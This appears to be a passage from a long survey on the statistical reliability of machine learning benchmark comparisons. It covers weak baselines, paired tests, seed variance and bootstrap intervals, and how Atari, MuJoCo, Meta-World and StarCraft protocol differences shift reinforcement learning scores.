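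Researchers compare film recommendation methods by their typical error in predicting the ratings in a data set called MovieLens 10M. Two papers that proposed new methods gave 0.8197 as the error of an older one, Bayesian matrix factorization. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, set up the older method carefully and got 0.7633, while the best new method from five years of papers had 0.7634. The earlier figure for the baseline was therefore too high by 0.056, about three times the improvement that new methods had made between 2013 and 2017.

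Repeated runs had not revealed the problem, since one paper reported a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for the badly tuned baseline. As Rendle and colleagues put it, statistical significance "measures the variance within one setup". The case shows that the published order was unreliable, but it does not prove that the new methods were useless, because Rendle and colleagues concede that those methods might also improve with more tuning. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) describes the same pattern as "propagation of weak baselines", in which later papers treat a method as a strong competitor although it often does no better than simple techniques.

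Weak baselines are still common. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks, such as molecules or citation links. In 67.1 percent of the papers he analyzed, at least one method had a score significantly below one that another paper had already published for it. This share probably overstates how common weak baselines are. Ritzert compared each score with the best earlier one, which benefits from luck, as described above. When neither paper gave a standard deviation, he counted any difference as significant, and some of the higher scores may come from different protocols. But the gaps were often large. In 38.5 percent of cases, the better published score was at least halfway from the paper's score for the method to the best known result on that data set.

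Copying could have prevented some of these errors. The rate was lower on the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a manually maintained leaderboard where authors can look up strong results.

### What an average leaves out

As in machine translation, a copied score usually comes without the system's individual answers, which could narrow the uncertainty. Some questions are hard for every model, and a team that has both models' answers can subtract the scores question by question, so that shared difficulty cancels. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas. If SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two averages (their expected chance error), the standard error of the difference is

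unpaired: √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

paired: √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. With equal standard errors and r = 0.5, pairing cuts the uncertainty by about 29 percent.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how large a gap between two models must be to count as significant on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. If each model solves about half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points at the usual 5 percent level. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. A reader who has only two published averages can't pair the results, so the threshold is 11 points, or 8 if both sources averaged over many answers.

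Pairing does not always change the conclusion. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without it. Correcting for the number of comparisons had more effect, and only three of the five differences remained significant. The correction matters because a false difference becomes more likely as the number of comparisons grows. In a simulation with four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19 percent of the time.

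A reader can estimate the standard error of a comparison from the published scores. Wang measured more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to that of one model alone, √(p(1 − p)/N) for a success rate p on N questions. By this rule, two models that solve about 79 percent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would need a gap of about 3.6 points, or two standard errors, to be reliably ranked. The median rise in the record in 2025 was 0.8 points. The rule applies only if both models faced the same questions under the same protocol, which readers often cannot confirm for a copied score.

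### Sixteen reversals and what pooling hides

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) examines when researchers can legitimately average over differing protocols. It separates features of a test that a result does not mention, such as the exact wording of the instructions, from features that the result's name includes, such as the number of solved examples in the prompt. Researchers should average over wordings if any wording could stand in for any other. But "zero-shot accuracy" (no examples) and "two-shot accuracy" (two examples) are different quantities, so each needs its own comparison. Researchers should decide which features to average over before they see the data, and if they are unsure about a feature, they should treat its settings as separate protocols.

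Li and Ni tested 15 openly available models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Eleven of the models also took three other multiple-choice tests, which gave 270 pairs to compare, counting each test separately. Every model answered the same questions under 16 prompt variants (four wordings times four orders of the answer options), both with no examples and with two. Li and Ni declared a winner only if the same model was clearly ahead in both settings, using intervals wide enough to allow for all the comparisons on a benchmark at once. They found a winner in 221 pairs. In 33 pairs the evidence was too weak in at least one setting, and in 16 pairs one model was clearly ahead with no examples and the other with two.

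On ARC-Easy, Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 points behind Llama-3.2-3B with no examples in the prompt and 16.6 points ahead with two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the change in order. The pooled analysis produced a single winner in 15 of the 16 pairs whose order reversed.

Fifteen of the 16 reversals involve Llama-3.2-3B, so they don't have 16 separate causes. The model's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 88.5 percent to 67.7 percent when the prompt included two examples, but it was about 89 percent when Li and Ni supplied the same examples as earlier turns in a chat. The drop on ARC-Easy therefore depended on a formatting choice that few papers would describe. Li and Ni did not repeat this check on the other three tests, which produced 11 of the 16 reversals. The models are also small and date from about 2024, and larger ones may be less sensitive to format.

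In simulations where one model was better in both settings, analyzing the settings separately gave the correct verdict for 89.5 percent of pairs, while pooling them found a winner in nearly all pairs. But when Li and Ni compared each model with itself, using a different half of its prompt variants on each side, pooling falsely declared a winner in 18.7 percent of comparisons and the separate analysis in 3.6 percent. Copied comparisons have the same weakness, since the two systems have usually seen different prompts, and adding more questions does not remove this bias. Li and Ni's guarantee therefore covers only models tested on one set of prompts, fixed in advance and shared by all. They offer no guarantee for scores from different test software.

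### When copying is sound

Copying both scores from the same source is usually safe if that source tested both systems in the same way, because the offsets largely cancel. The risk comes from setting a copied score beside a new one, or beside a score from another paper. Such a comparison can still be sound if the measured lead is larger than

largest plausible offset + 1.96 × σ√(1/n_A + 1/n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of runs behind the two scores. With σ = 0.10, five runs each and a possible offset of 0.10, the lead must exceed 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. If the protocols match exactly, 0.12 is enough.

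A reader can apply this rule only if the source states its protocol, number of runs and some measure of spread, and reports an average rather than a maximum. Miller notes that if two reports give standard errors, a reader can test the difference between their scores even if the reports used different random subsets of the questions. Releasing per-question results would also make a paired test possible.

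The copied baseline also needs to be good. Rendle and colleagues cite the Netflix Prize, a film-rating prediction contest that ended in 2009, as a case where published baselines became trustworthy. The contest rewarded low error however contestants achieved it, so they kept improving simple methods, and the reported error of plain matrix factorization fell from about 0.93 to 0.90. Academic researchers get little credit for making an old method work better.

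Researchers who cannot re-run every baseline can re-run one or two of the copied ones and compare the scores with the published figures. A large mismatch is a good reason to distrust the whole column. A match is a weaker reason to trust it, because the gap between re-run and published scores can differ from model to model, as it did when the Amazon team changed the simulated customer.

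## Reinforcement learning agents re-run with many seeds

The chance that a leaderboard ranks methods in the wrong order depends heavily on how much their scores vary from run to run. Reinforcement learning researchers have measured this variation by training the same agents many times. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2021, and newer agents have replaced most of the ones they tested, but researchers still compare agents in much the same way.

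### Ten runs of one algorithm

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, studied TRPO and DDPG on Hopper and HalfCheetah. They trained TRPO ten times with its best settings, changing only the seed, and split the runs at random into two groups of five. On HalfCheetah, the two groups' average learning curves (return plotted against training time) were so far apart that they seemed to come from different algorithms. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016, far below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. On Hopper the gap was not significant.

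A researcher who labelled one HalfCheetah group "TRPO" and the other "our method" could have published the difference as an improvement. The experiment is better known from a later paper by Henderson and colleagues, which has the same two lead authors as the earlier one. Both papers report the same test statistic to four decimal places, so they almost certainly describe the same ten runs and should count as one piece of evidence.

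The experiment shows that such a split can happen, but not how often. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of them would show a significant difference at the 5 percent level. The p-value is also probably too small, because the test covered the whole of training and neighboring points on a learning curve are not independent. Even the most lopsided of the 126 splits comes up in 0.8 percent of random draws, which is five times the reported p-value.

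Deliberately selecting the best seeds or runs is a more serious worry. Islam and colleagues noticed that several public codebases included tools to search for the best seed. Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs in seven earlier papers. Five used three to nine runs, and the other two reported only the best few.

### The same algorithm in different code

Henderson and colleagues also trained three public implementations of TRPO and three of DDPG, with nearly the same settings and five runs each. These are the average returns with a small network of two 64-unit layers:

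| Algorithm | Code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| TRPO | rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 | 1,632 |
| DDPG | rllabplusplus | 2,771 | 593 |
| DDPG | rllab | 1,573 | 749 |

With OpenAI's code for both algorithms, DDPG scores 4,198 on HalfCheetah and TRPO scores 205. A team that took TRPO from its original code and DDPG from rllab would put TRPO ahead, 1,939 to 1,573. No codebase consistently gives the highest scores, since OpenAI's version of TRPO is the worst of the three TRPO implementations on HalfCheetah and the best on Hopper.

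The settings matter as much as the code. With a larger network, DDPG's return on HalfCheetah rose from 4,198 to 5,579, while PPO's fell from 2,201 to −1,180. Giving every algorithm the same network can therefore strongly favor one of them. Islam and colleagues found that the larger network was also the best for TRPO on HalfCheetah, but two papers that used TRPO as a baseline had given it a smaller one.

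An author copying a TRPO score for HalfCheetah could therefore choose from widely different results. The paper that introduced rllab reported an average return of 1,914 after 500 rounds of training. Islam and colleagues got 3,576 from the same codebase with their tuned settings, and Henderson and colleagues got 1,046 from OpenAI's codebase. Three other papers reported only the highest average return reached during training, which ranged from 2,889 to 4,855.

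The problem with codebases remains even for these old algorithms. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) concludes that researchers cannot substitute one library's implementation of an algorithm for another's.

### Five Atari agents, 100 runs each

The 2017 experiments used five or ten runs of each algorithm, too few to show how often a published ranking would change. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues ran a much larger study on Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits an agent to 100,000 steps of practice (two to three hours of play) on each of 26 games. Most papers using this benchmark ran each agent three or five times and compared agents by their median normalized score across the games.

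The researchers tested five published agents, all descended from an Atari agent called Rainbow. DER (Data-Efficient Rainbow) and OTR (OverTrained Rainbow) are versions of Rainbow adjusted to learn from little practice. DrQ trains on slightly altered copies of the screen images, CURL learns to recognize two altered copies of one image as the same, and SPR learns to predict its own future internal representations. The researchers trained each agent 100 times on every game, and did the same for a variant of DrQ and a second set of DER runs. This came to 18,200 training runs, or roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days on a single graphics chip.

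They then simulated what a paper with few runs would have reported:

1. Take one agent's 100 scores on each of the 26 games.
2. Choose N, the number of runs in the agent's original paper: 5 for DER, OTR and DrQ, 10 for SPR and 20 for CURL.
3. Draw N of the 100 runs at random, putting each one back before drawing the next.
4. Average the N scores on each game, and take the median of the 26 averages.
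5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 100,000 times.

The 100,000 medians show the range of results the original team could have obtained by luck. The ranges were wide, and several published medians were far from the middle of their ranges. The published figures put OTR ahead of DER, but the re-runs suggest DER may be the better agent.

Luck may not fully explain that reversal. Neither DER nor OTR had public code for this benchmark, so Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own and changed one of DER's settings to match DrQ and SPR. Part of DER's gain could come from these changes. But the width of the ranges does not depend on the published figures, so the finding that five runs are too few still holds.

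Agarwal and colleagues estimated that comparing medians on this benchmark takes 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that some researchers believed would be enough. To test this, they compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to reliably detect a 25 percent improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10 percent improvement. Even with 100 runs each, the medians of SPR and an unaltered copy could differ by as much as 20 percent.

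A non-significant difference between two agents over a few runs is also weak evidence that they perform equally well. SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs showed that it was real.

Fixing the seeds does not solve the problem. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because graphics chips do not always carry out a calculation the same way. Even if fixed seeds gave identical results, those results would describe performance only on those seeds, which might favor one agent over another.

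### The best of ten evaluations

Researchers usually score an agent by averaging its returns at the end of training. CURL's developers instead evaluated the agent ten times during training and reported the best result. Luck and fluctuations in the agent's performance during training both inflate this score, just as luck inflates the best of several runs.

Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to DER, the baseline that CURL had seemed to beat, and DER's score rose far above CURL's published score. When both agents were evaluated under a common rule, the results strongly favored DER. CURL's developers had used 20 runs, the most of any of the five teams, but more runs cannot remove a bias caused by different evaluation protocols.

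A similar problem affected SUNRISE, another agent whose developers used DER as a baseline. They tried eight configurations with three runs each and reported the best configuration separately for every game. Agarwal and colleagues did the same with DER, varying only a dummy setting that had no effect, so the eight configurations were identical. Picking the best configuration for each game could by itself explain much of SUNRISE's advantage. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, the best of eight three-run averages exceeds the true average by about 0.82σ on each game.

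Some researchers defend reporting the best of several runs because a user could also train an agent several times and keep the best one. Agarwal and colleagues reply that training N agents and keeping the best is a different algorithm, and that the best of N runs is one run of that algorithm. A fair test would repeat the whole procedure many times and let the baseline use it too.

### Interquartile means, bootstrap intervals and profiles

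Few teams have the computing power for 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed ways to get more information from three to ten runs and released software for this called rliable.

They recommend the interquartile mean as a single summary figure. Suppose an agent plays two games, with four runs on each, and its eight normalized scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1.0 and 9.0. The ordinary mean is 1.44, higher than seven of the eight scores. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, which gives (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.35. It would not change if the top score rose from 9 to 90.

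The median also resists outliers, but it depends on only one or two games in the middle of the ranking, and an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without lowering it. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of all the scores, so it varies less and has a much smaller bias. For SPR, the expected median with three runs differs by 0.05 from the expected median with 100 runs, while the difference for the interquartile mean is 0.006.

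To show the uncertainty, they recommend a stratified bootstrap. A computer draws N runs with replacement from the N available on each game, calculates the summary figure from the new set, and repeats this 50,000 times. The confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results. "Stratified" means that runs are drawn separately for each game, so every game keeps its weight.

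Three runs are too few even for this method. A bootstrap can reuse only the scores it has, which makes its spread too small. For an average over many games,

bootstrap width / correct width = √((N − 1) / N)

With three runs, a nominal 95 percent interval is 82 percent as wide as it should be, so it contains the true value about 89 percent of the time. With ten runs, it contains the true value about 94 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 200 runs of DER and found that the intervals were good with about ten runs but too narrow with three. For the average score on a single game, which has far fewer runs behind it, 30 runs were often not enough.

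Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic in *Position*. They ran eight older algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small classic tasks, treated the results as the true performance, and checked how often bootstrap intervals from smaller samples missed it. They concluded that researchers should not rely on these intervals with fewer than 100 runs per task. Their test was stricter because it required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at the same time. They also used the ordinary mean and normalized each score by the performance of other algorithms, which adds noise. Ranking eight agents takes many more runs than describing one, for which ten may be enough.

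A single figure can still hide where an agent does well. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of all runs that score above each possible threshold τ:

profile at τ = (number of scores above τ) / (number of games × runs per game)

For the eight scores above, the profile at τ = 0.25 is 5/8. If one agent's curve is higher everywhere, that agent is better by any sensible summary, but curves often cross. On the full Atari benchmark, with 200 million frames of play, an agent called IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human score but fewer above most lower thresholds. Their ranking depends on how the author summarizes the scores.

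### Claimed improvements on other benchmarks

Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to several existing comparisons, mostly using individual runs that the original researchers had sent them. One comparison covered nine agents on six commonly used simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The developers of eight of the agents had claimed an improvement over at least one of the others. Once the analysis allowed for chance, most of the agents did not consistently rank above those their developers said they had beaten, and the confidence intervals for the mean scores overlapped heavily.

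The M-IQN agent's developers had claimed a higher median than Rainbow's on the full Atari benchmark, but the intervals for the two medians overlapped considerably. The M-IQN scores came from three runs per game.

Procgen is a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, which tests whether an agent can handle levels it has not seen. For Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of agent X beats a random run of agent Y, averaged over the games. With ten runs of each agent, there are 100 pairs per game, and the probability for that game is the share of pairs X wins, counting ties as half. Several claimed improvements had a probability of only 50 to 70 percent. UCB-DrAC had a 40 to 50 percent chance of beating an older method called PLR, so the claimed improvement may not exist.

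An agent with a real lead can have a probability of only 60 percent, so that figure does not mean the claim has a 40 percent chance of being false. In the earlier example, with a true gap of 0.05 and noise of 0.10 per run, the better system wins 64 percent of single-run comparisons. The measure also ignores the size of the lead, so an agent that is always better by 1 percent would score 100 percent. The Procgen results are therefore better evidence that many improvements were small compared with the noise than that they did not exist. A reader who copies one run of each agent can expect to get the order wrong about a third of the time or more.

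### Failed runs behind a narrow interval

Most of these methods measure how precisely researchers know an agent's average score. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much individual runs differ. They trained PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, another widely used algorithm) 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks and scored each run by its average return over all of training.

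Only about 32 percent of the score distributions passed a standard test for normality. Some of the others had a long tail on one side, and some had two peaks because only some runs learned the task. The 32 percent figure makes the problem look a little worse than it is for rankings, because with 100 runs the test can detect quite small departures from normality, and averages of several runs are closer to normal than single runs. But two peaks are a serious problem for a comparison with only three or five runs.

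About 30 percent of the PPO runs failed on a pendulum swing-up task. An average can hide such failures. If 70 of 100 runs scored 800 and the other 30 scored 0, the average would be 560, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 490 to 630, even though no run scored near that range. The interval is narrow because it describes the uncertainty in the average, which shrinks as the number of runs grows, while the share of failures stays the same.

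Reporting the standard deviation does not help much. In this example it is 367, so a plot of the average plus or minus one standard deviation covers 193 to 927 and leaves out every failed run. The interquartile mean, 720, is worse here than the ordinary mean because it discards 25 of the 30 failures. Jordan and colleagues kept the ordinary mean in their study partly because it includes the worst runs, which matter to anyone who needs an algorithm to work every time.

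A small set of runs may include no failures. The chance that every run of this imaginary agent succeeds is 17 percent with five runs and 34 percent with three. If they all succeeded, the paper would report an average of 800 with no spread, and anyone who copied that figure would have a score 240 points too high.

Tanaka and Mahmood suggest reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs. They also tested two newer algorithms, TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment and plan with it. The table gives scores as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over 48 tasks. The last two rows cover only the final 100,000 steps of training.

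| Measure | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, whole of training | 28.1 | 26.8 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
| Mean, final steps | 29.9 | 32.5 | 48.1 | 48.7 |
| 5th percentile, final steps | 21.1 | 25.9 | 41.6 | 38.7 |

PPO beats SAC over all of training, but SAC is ahead at the end, despite having a tenth as many training steps. TD-MPC2 has a higher mean than TD-MPC, but TD-MPC does better in its worst runs. With 100 runs per task, the choice of seeds explains little of these differences, so the ranking depends mainly on which measure the table reports.

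Some comparisons are reliable with very few runs. Tanaka and Mahmood also trained Rainbow and DQN, the older agent that Rainbow improved on, 100 times each on five Atari games. On average, Rainbow's 5th percentile was 49 percent of the maximum and DQN's 95th percentile was 28 percent, so almost any pair of runs would have ranked the two correctly. Ordinary image classifiers varied much less than reinforcement learning agents. The middle 90 percent of classifier runs covered at most 5 percent of the scale, compared with an average of 29 percent for PPO on the tasks that all four algorithms could learn. Run-to-run variation is probably a smaller problem in tables of image classifiers than in tables of agents.

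### How many runs papers use now

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted how many runs reinforcement learning papers use. Jordan and colleagues surveyed 144 papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference and found that 91 percent compared performance on benchmarks, but they sorted the papers by type of experiment, not by number of runs. The best recent estimate is in the review *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), which describes 5 to 20 runs as standard practice. That would be an improvement on the 3 to 10 that Agarwal and colleagues described in 2021, though one review's general description is weak evidence.

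Five runs are still too few for many comparisons. *CRAX* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports the same comparison with 3 runs and with 20. With three, the intervals overlapped for most of training and the order of the methods was unclear. Averaged over the tasks, the 95 percent interval was about ±90 percent of the mean score with two runs, ±40 percent with three and ±22 percent with five. The CRAX team concluded that runs beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, but five seem too few to rank two methods that differ by 10 percent.

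The newer statistics have spread, but researchers sometimes apply them where they do not work well. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) gives stratified bootstrap intervals for 56 Atari games with three runs on each, and describes them as robust. Agarwal and colleagues found that such intervals are too narrow with three runs. Drawing more bootstrap samples, even 50,000, makes the calculation more precise but adds no information about the agent.

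Resampling the wrong thing causes larger errors. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes training an AI agent to use websites. In an early draft, the researchers reported that four attempts at training had produced no successes in 14 trials of one click, and concluded that training could not teach it. When they repeated the training with five seeds, the success rates on new examples were 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 percent, so their original conclusion had rested on unlucky runs.

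Their new average of 53 percent has a bootstrap interval of 44 to 63 percent, but all five runs fall outside that interval, three above and two below. Resampling the five runs would give an interval of roughly 20 to 80 percent. The narrower interval probably comes from resampling individual test attempts, which shows how precisely the team measured these five agents but not how a sixth would do. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) similarly warns that, for agents that operate computers, resampling only the attempts leaves out the differences between test scenarios. Its proposed bootstrap resamples the scenarios first and then the attempts within each.

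*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates three sources of variation in scores on a game with randomly generated maps: the training seed, the choice of test maps, and chance during evaluation. Running more evaluation episodes reduces only the last, so a team that tests one trained agent on thousands of episodes can report a very precise score that another training run would not reproduce.

Publishing every run would let readers do these calculations themselves. Agarwal and colleagues released all their runs, and they could re-examine most of the DeepMind Control results without training anything because other researchers had shared theirs. They had no individual runs for CURL and SUNRISE on those tasks, so they had to use a cruder interval. An author who copies a score from a paper that publishes its runs can calculate the score's uncertainty, but cannot detect a difference in protocol from the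 runs.

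## The same agent under different environment versions, evaluation rules and normalizations

Researchers have directly measured how some protocol differences shift scores by changing a rule while keeping the agent the same. The main Atari and MuJoCo measurements date from 2017 to 2020 and involve older agents. The software has kept changing since then, and results from 2025 and 2026 show similar problems.

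### Atari agents that memorize

The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and neither did the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the software that most researchers use to run its games. Every game started in the same state and the same joystick moves always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by memorizing a good sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested an agent called the Brute, which records every sequence it has tried and mostly repeats the best one. Under an earlier protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

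Their remedy, sticky actions, gives the ALE a 25 percent chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of its new one. Machado and colleagues trained the Brute, DQN and Sarsa (a simpler learning method with hand-designed screen features) for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions.

| Agent | Asterix, original | Asterix, sticky | Space Invaders, original | Space Invaders, sticky |
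|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Brute | 6,909 | 308 | 1,432 | 148 |
| Sarsa | 4,173 | 3,411 | 723 | 583 |
| DQN | 3,501 | 3,123 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute drops from first to last in both games. Machado and colleagues concluded that sticky actions substantially affect only the Brute. That is fair as a statement about the size of the effect, but a small difference can still reorder two close agents. On Space Invaders, Sarsa leads DQN by 50 points under the original rules and trails it by 104 with sticky actions. Both gaps are more than twice their standard error, so the reversal probably isn't due to chance. A table that listed Sarsa's 723 from the original rules beside DQN's 687 with sticky actions would rank Sarsa first, although DQN scores higher when both use sticky actions.

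Comparisons are more reliable when the gap between two agents' scores is larger. In *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for training reinforcement learning agents, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both Rainbow and DQN, but Rainbow stayed ahead.

### Time limits, lost lives and checkpoints

Machado and colleagues stopped each game after five minutes, while most other papers of the period allowed 30. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies and keeps scoring at a steady rate, so a 30-minute score is about six times a five-minute one.

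In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained Rainbow and their improved version, Rainbow-IQN, on 61 games and scored both agents with a five-minute limit, a 30-minute limit and no limit. The scores below cover the 58 games that have a human world record, on a scale where random play is 0% and the record is 100%.

| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
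|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35 | 2.61 | 14.86 | 17.62 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61 | 2.81 | 17.09 | 20.18 |
| None | 2.83 | 3.13 | 24.54 | 30.89 |

Rainbow-IQN scores higher than Rainbow under every time limit. But someone who ran Rainbow without a limit and copied the 30-minute figures for Rainbow-IQN would put Rainbow ahead, by 24.5 to 20.2 on the mean and 2.83 to 2.81 on the median. The 0.02-point difference in the medians is too small to matter, since the medians varied by about 0.2 points between seeds. The difference in the means is larger, but most games had only one run of each agent.

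Time limits also create false ties. When several agents survive to the limit, as on Atlantis and Video Pinball, the differences between their scores are mostly noise. Some published scores do not fit the stated limit. The paper that introduced PPO reports 2,311,815 points on Atlantis, which Toromanoff and colleagues think is impossible in 30 minutes. The developers of another agent, C51, made the same mistake and later published a correction.

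Removing the limit exposed faults in the ALE. Battle Zone can hang forever, so Toromanoff and colleagues end a game after five minutes without reward. In Asterix, the score counter rolls over at one million and the ALE subtracts a million points, so an agent that plays almost perfectly can score lower than a weaker one.

The effect of how training handles lost lives is harder to isolate. Many Atari games give the player several lives. DQN and Rainbow were trained on games that ended when the agent lost its first life, but tested on full games. Ending training games early can teach an agent to avoid dying, but Machado and colleagues cite evidence that it can also hurt performance. They recommend ending a training game only when the game is actually over.

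Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under this rule, with sticky actions and the full set of 18 joystick actions. Its median score fell from the published 4.20 percent of the record to 2.61 percent. This 1.59-point drop is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap they found between DQN and Rainbow under common rules, so a change of protocol could hide most of Rainbow's improvement over DQN. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the lives rule. Rainbow's developers had also reported the score of their agent's best saved copy, while Toromanoff and colleagues averaged the last 100 training games, and that change alone would lower the score.

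The choice of checkpoint (the saved copy of the agent whose score is reported) can matter more than any of these rules. Machado and colleagues scored Sarsa and DQN at several points in training. On Centipede, Sarsa scored 15,600 to DQN's 2,555 after 100 million frames, but 1,189 to DQN's 2,839 after 200 million. Reporting the best checkpoint, as CURL's developers did, would hide Sarsa's drop.

Centipede is an extreme case. Between 100 and 200 million frames, Sarsa's score fell significantly in only three of the 60 games. Training length also affects the overall ranking, because DQN learns slowly. DQN beat Sarsa in fewer than a fifth of the games after 10 million frames but had caught up by 100 million.

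### Versions of simulated robots and StarCraft

*OpenAI Gym* (2016) introduced a toolkit that became the usual way to run these benchmarks. The paper said that any change to an environment would raise its version number, because results from before and after the change would not be comparable. The Farama Foundation now maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, whose MuJoCo robot environments are now at version 5.

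Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists the bugs that the latest version fixes. One robot's right foot had less than half the friction of its left. Some robots received a reward for being "healthy" even after falling into an unhealthy position. A penalty for hard contact with the ground had always been zero. Now that it applies, an agent that moves in the same way can get a lower return. The announcement gives no measured differences in score.

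The maintainers recommend v5 and keep older versions only so that researchers can reproduce earlier results, according to Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* documentation. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* record that in June 2025 they moved v2 and v3 into a separate package because those versions depend on an unmaintained library, which makes them less convenient to use. A researcher who wants to compare with a v2 score from 2018 must install old software, re-run the old method on v5 or accept a mismatch.

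The mismatch may be small for many tasks. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) notes that a baseline algorithm performed similarly across Gym versions on most environments but not all, and that many papers do not state their version. The Gym version alone also does not fully specify the environment. According to *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020), combining MuJoCo 2.0 with any Gym release up to 0.15.4 wrongly set the contact forces that the agent observes to zero. This made new results incomparable with earlier ones, even though the task name had not changed.

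*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) covers six combinations of Gymnasium and MuJoCo releases on a reaching arm and two pole-balancing tasks. Only 26 of 75 pairs of setups differed at all, and those differences were below 10⁻¹³, the size of ordinary rounding error. Updating the physics library under a fixed environment version therefore hardly changes these tasks. None of them involves walking, where contact with the ground can amplify a rounding difference, but the effect there would probably resemble changing the seed rather than adding a consistent offset.

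The same environment name can also refer to different simulations. The simulation library EnvPool still accepts the v2 and v3 names but runs them on MuJoCo 3.6.0 with code that follows v4 and v5, according to its *Mujoco (gym)* documentation. Two papers could therefore both report scores on "Hopper-v2" but use different physics engines.

Version 2 of Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, tripled the size of the agent's observations and completely rewrote the rewards. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this change from v1 as the reason its scores were lower than an earlier study's. Papers continued to mix the two versions. *Meta-World+* (2025) describes published results under the old and new rewards as not comparable, and gives new results for several methods under both, with ten seeds each.

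Research on teams of agents has a similar problem with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle. Its designers rated the difficulty of the maps on version 4.6.2 of the game, but many researchers later used 4.10, which is easier. *HAVEN* (2021) mentions the version as a possible reason some of its baseline results differ from the literature. *RiskQ* (2023) quotes an earlier paper's warning that "performance is not comparable across versions".

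There is little evidence that the StarCraft version changes the ranking of algorithms as well as their scores. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) says the ranking should be much the same on 4.10, but does not test this. The RiskQ team ran one map on both 4.6.2 and 4.10, and their method did well on each. Even if the ranking is the same on both versions, it holds only when every method runs on the same one. A win rate copied from 4.10 would make an old method look too strong beside a new one tested on 4.6.2.

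### Offline data sets

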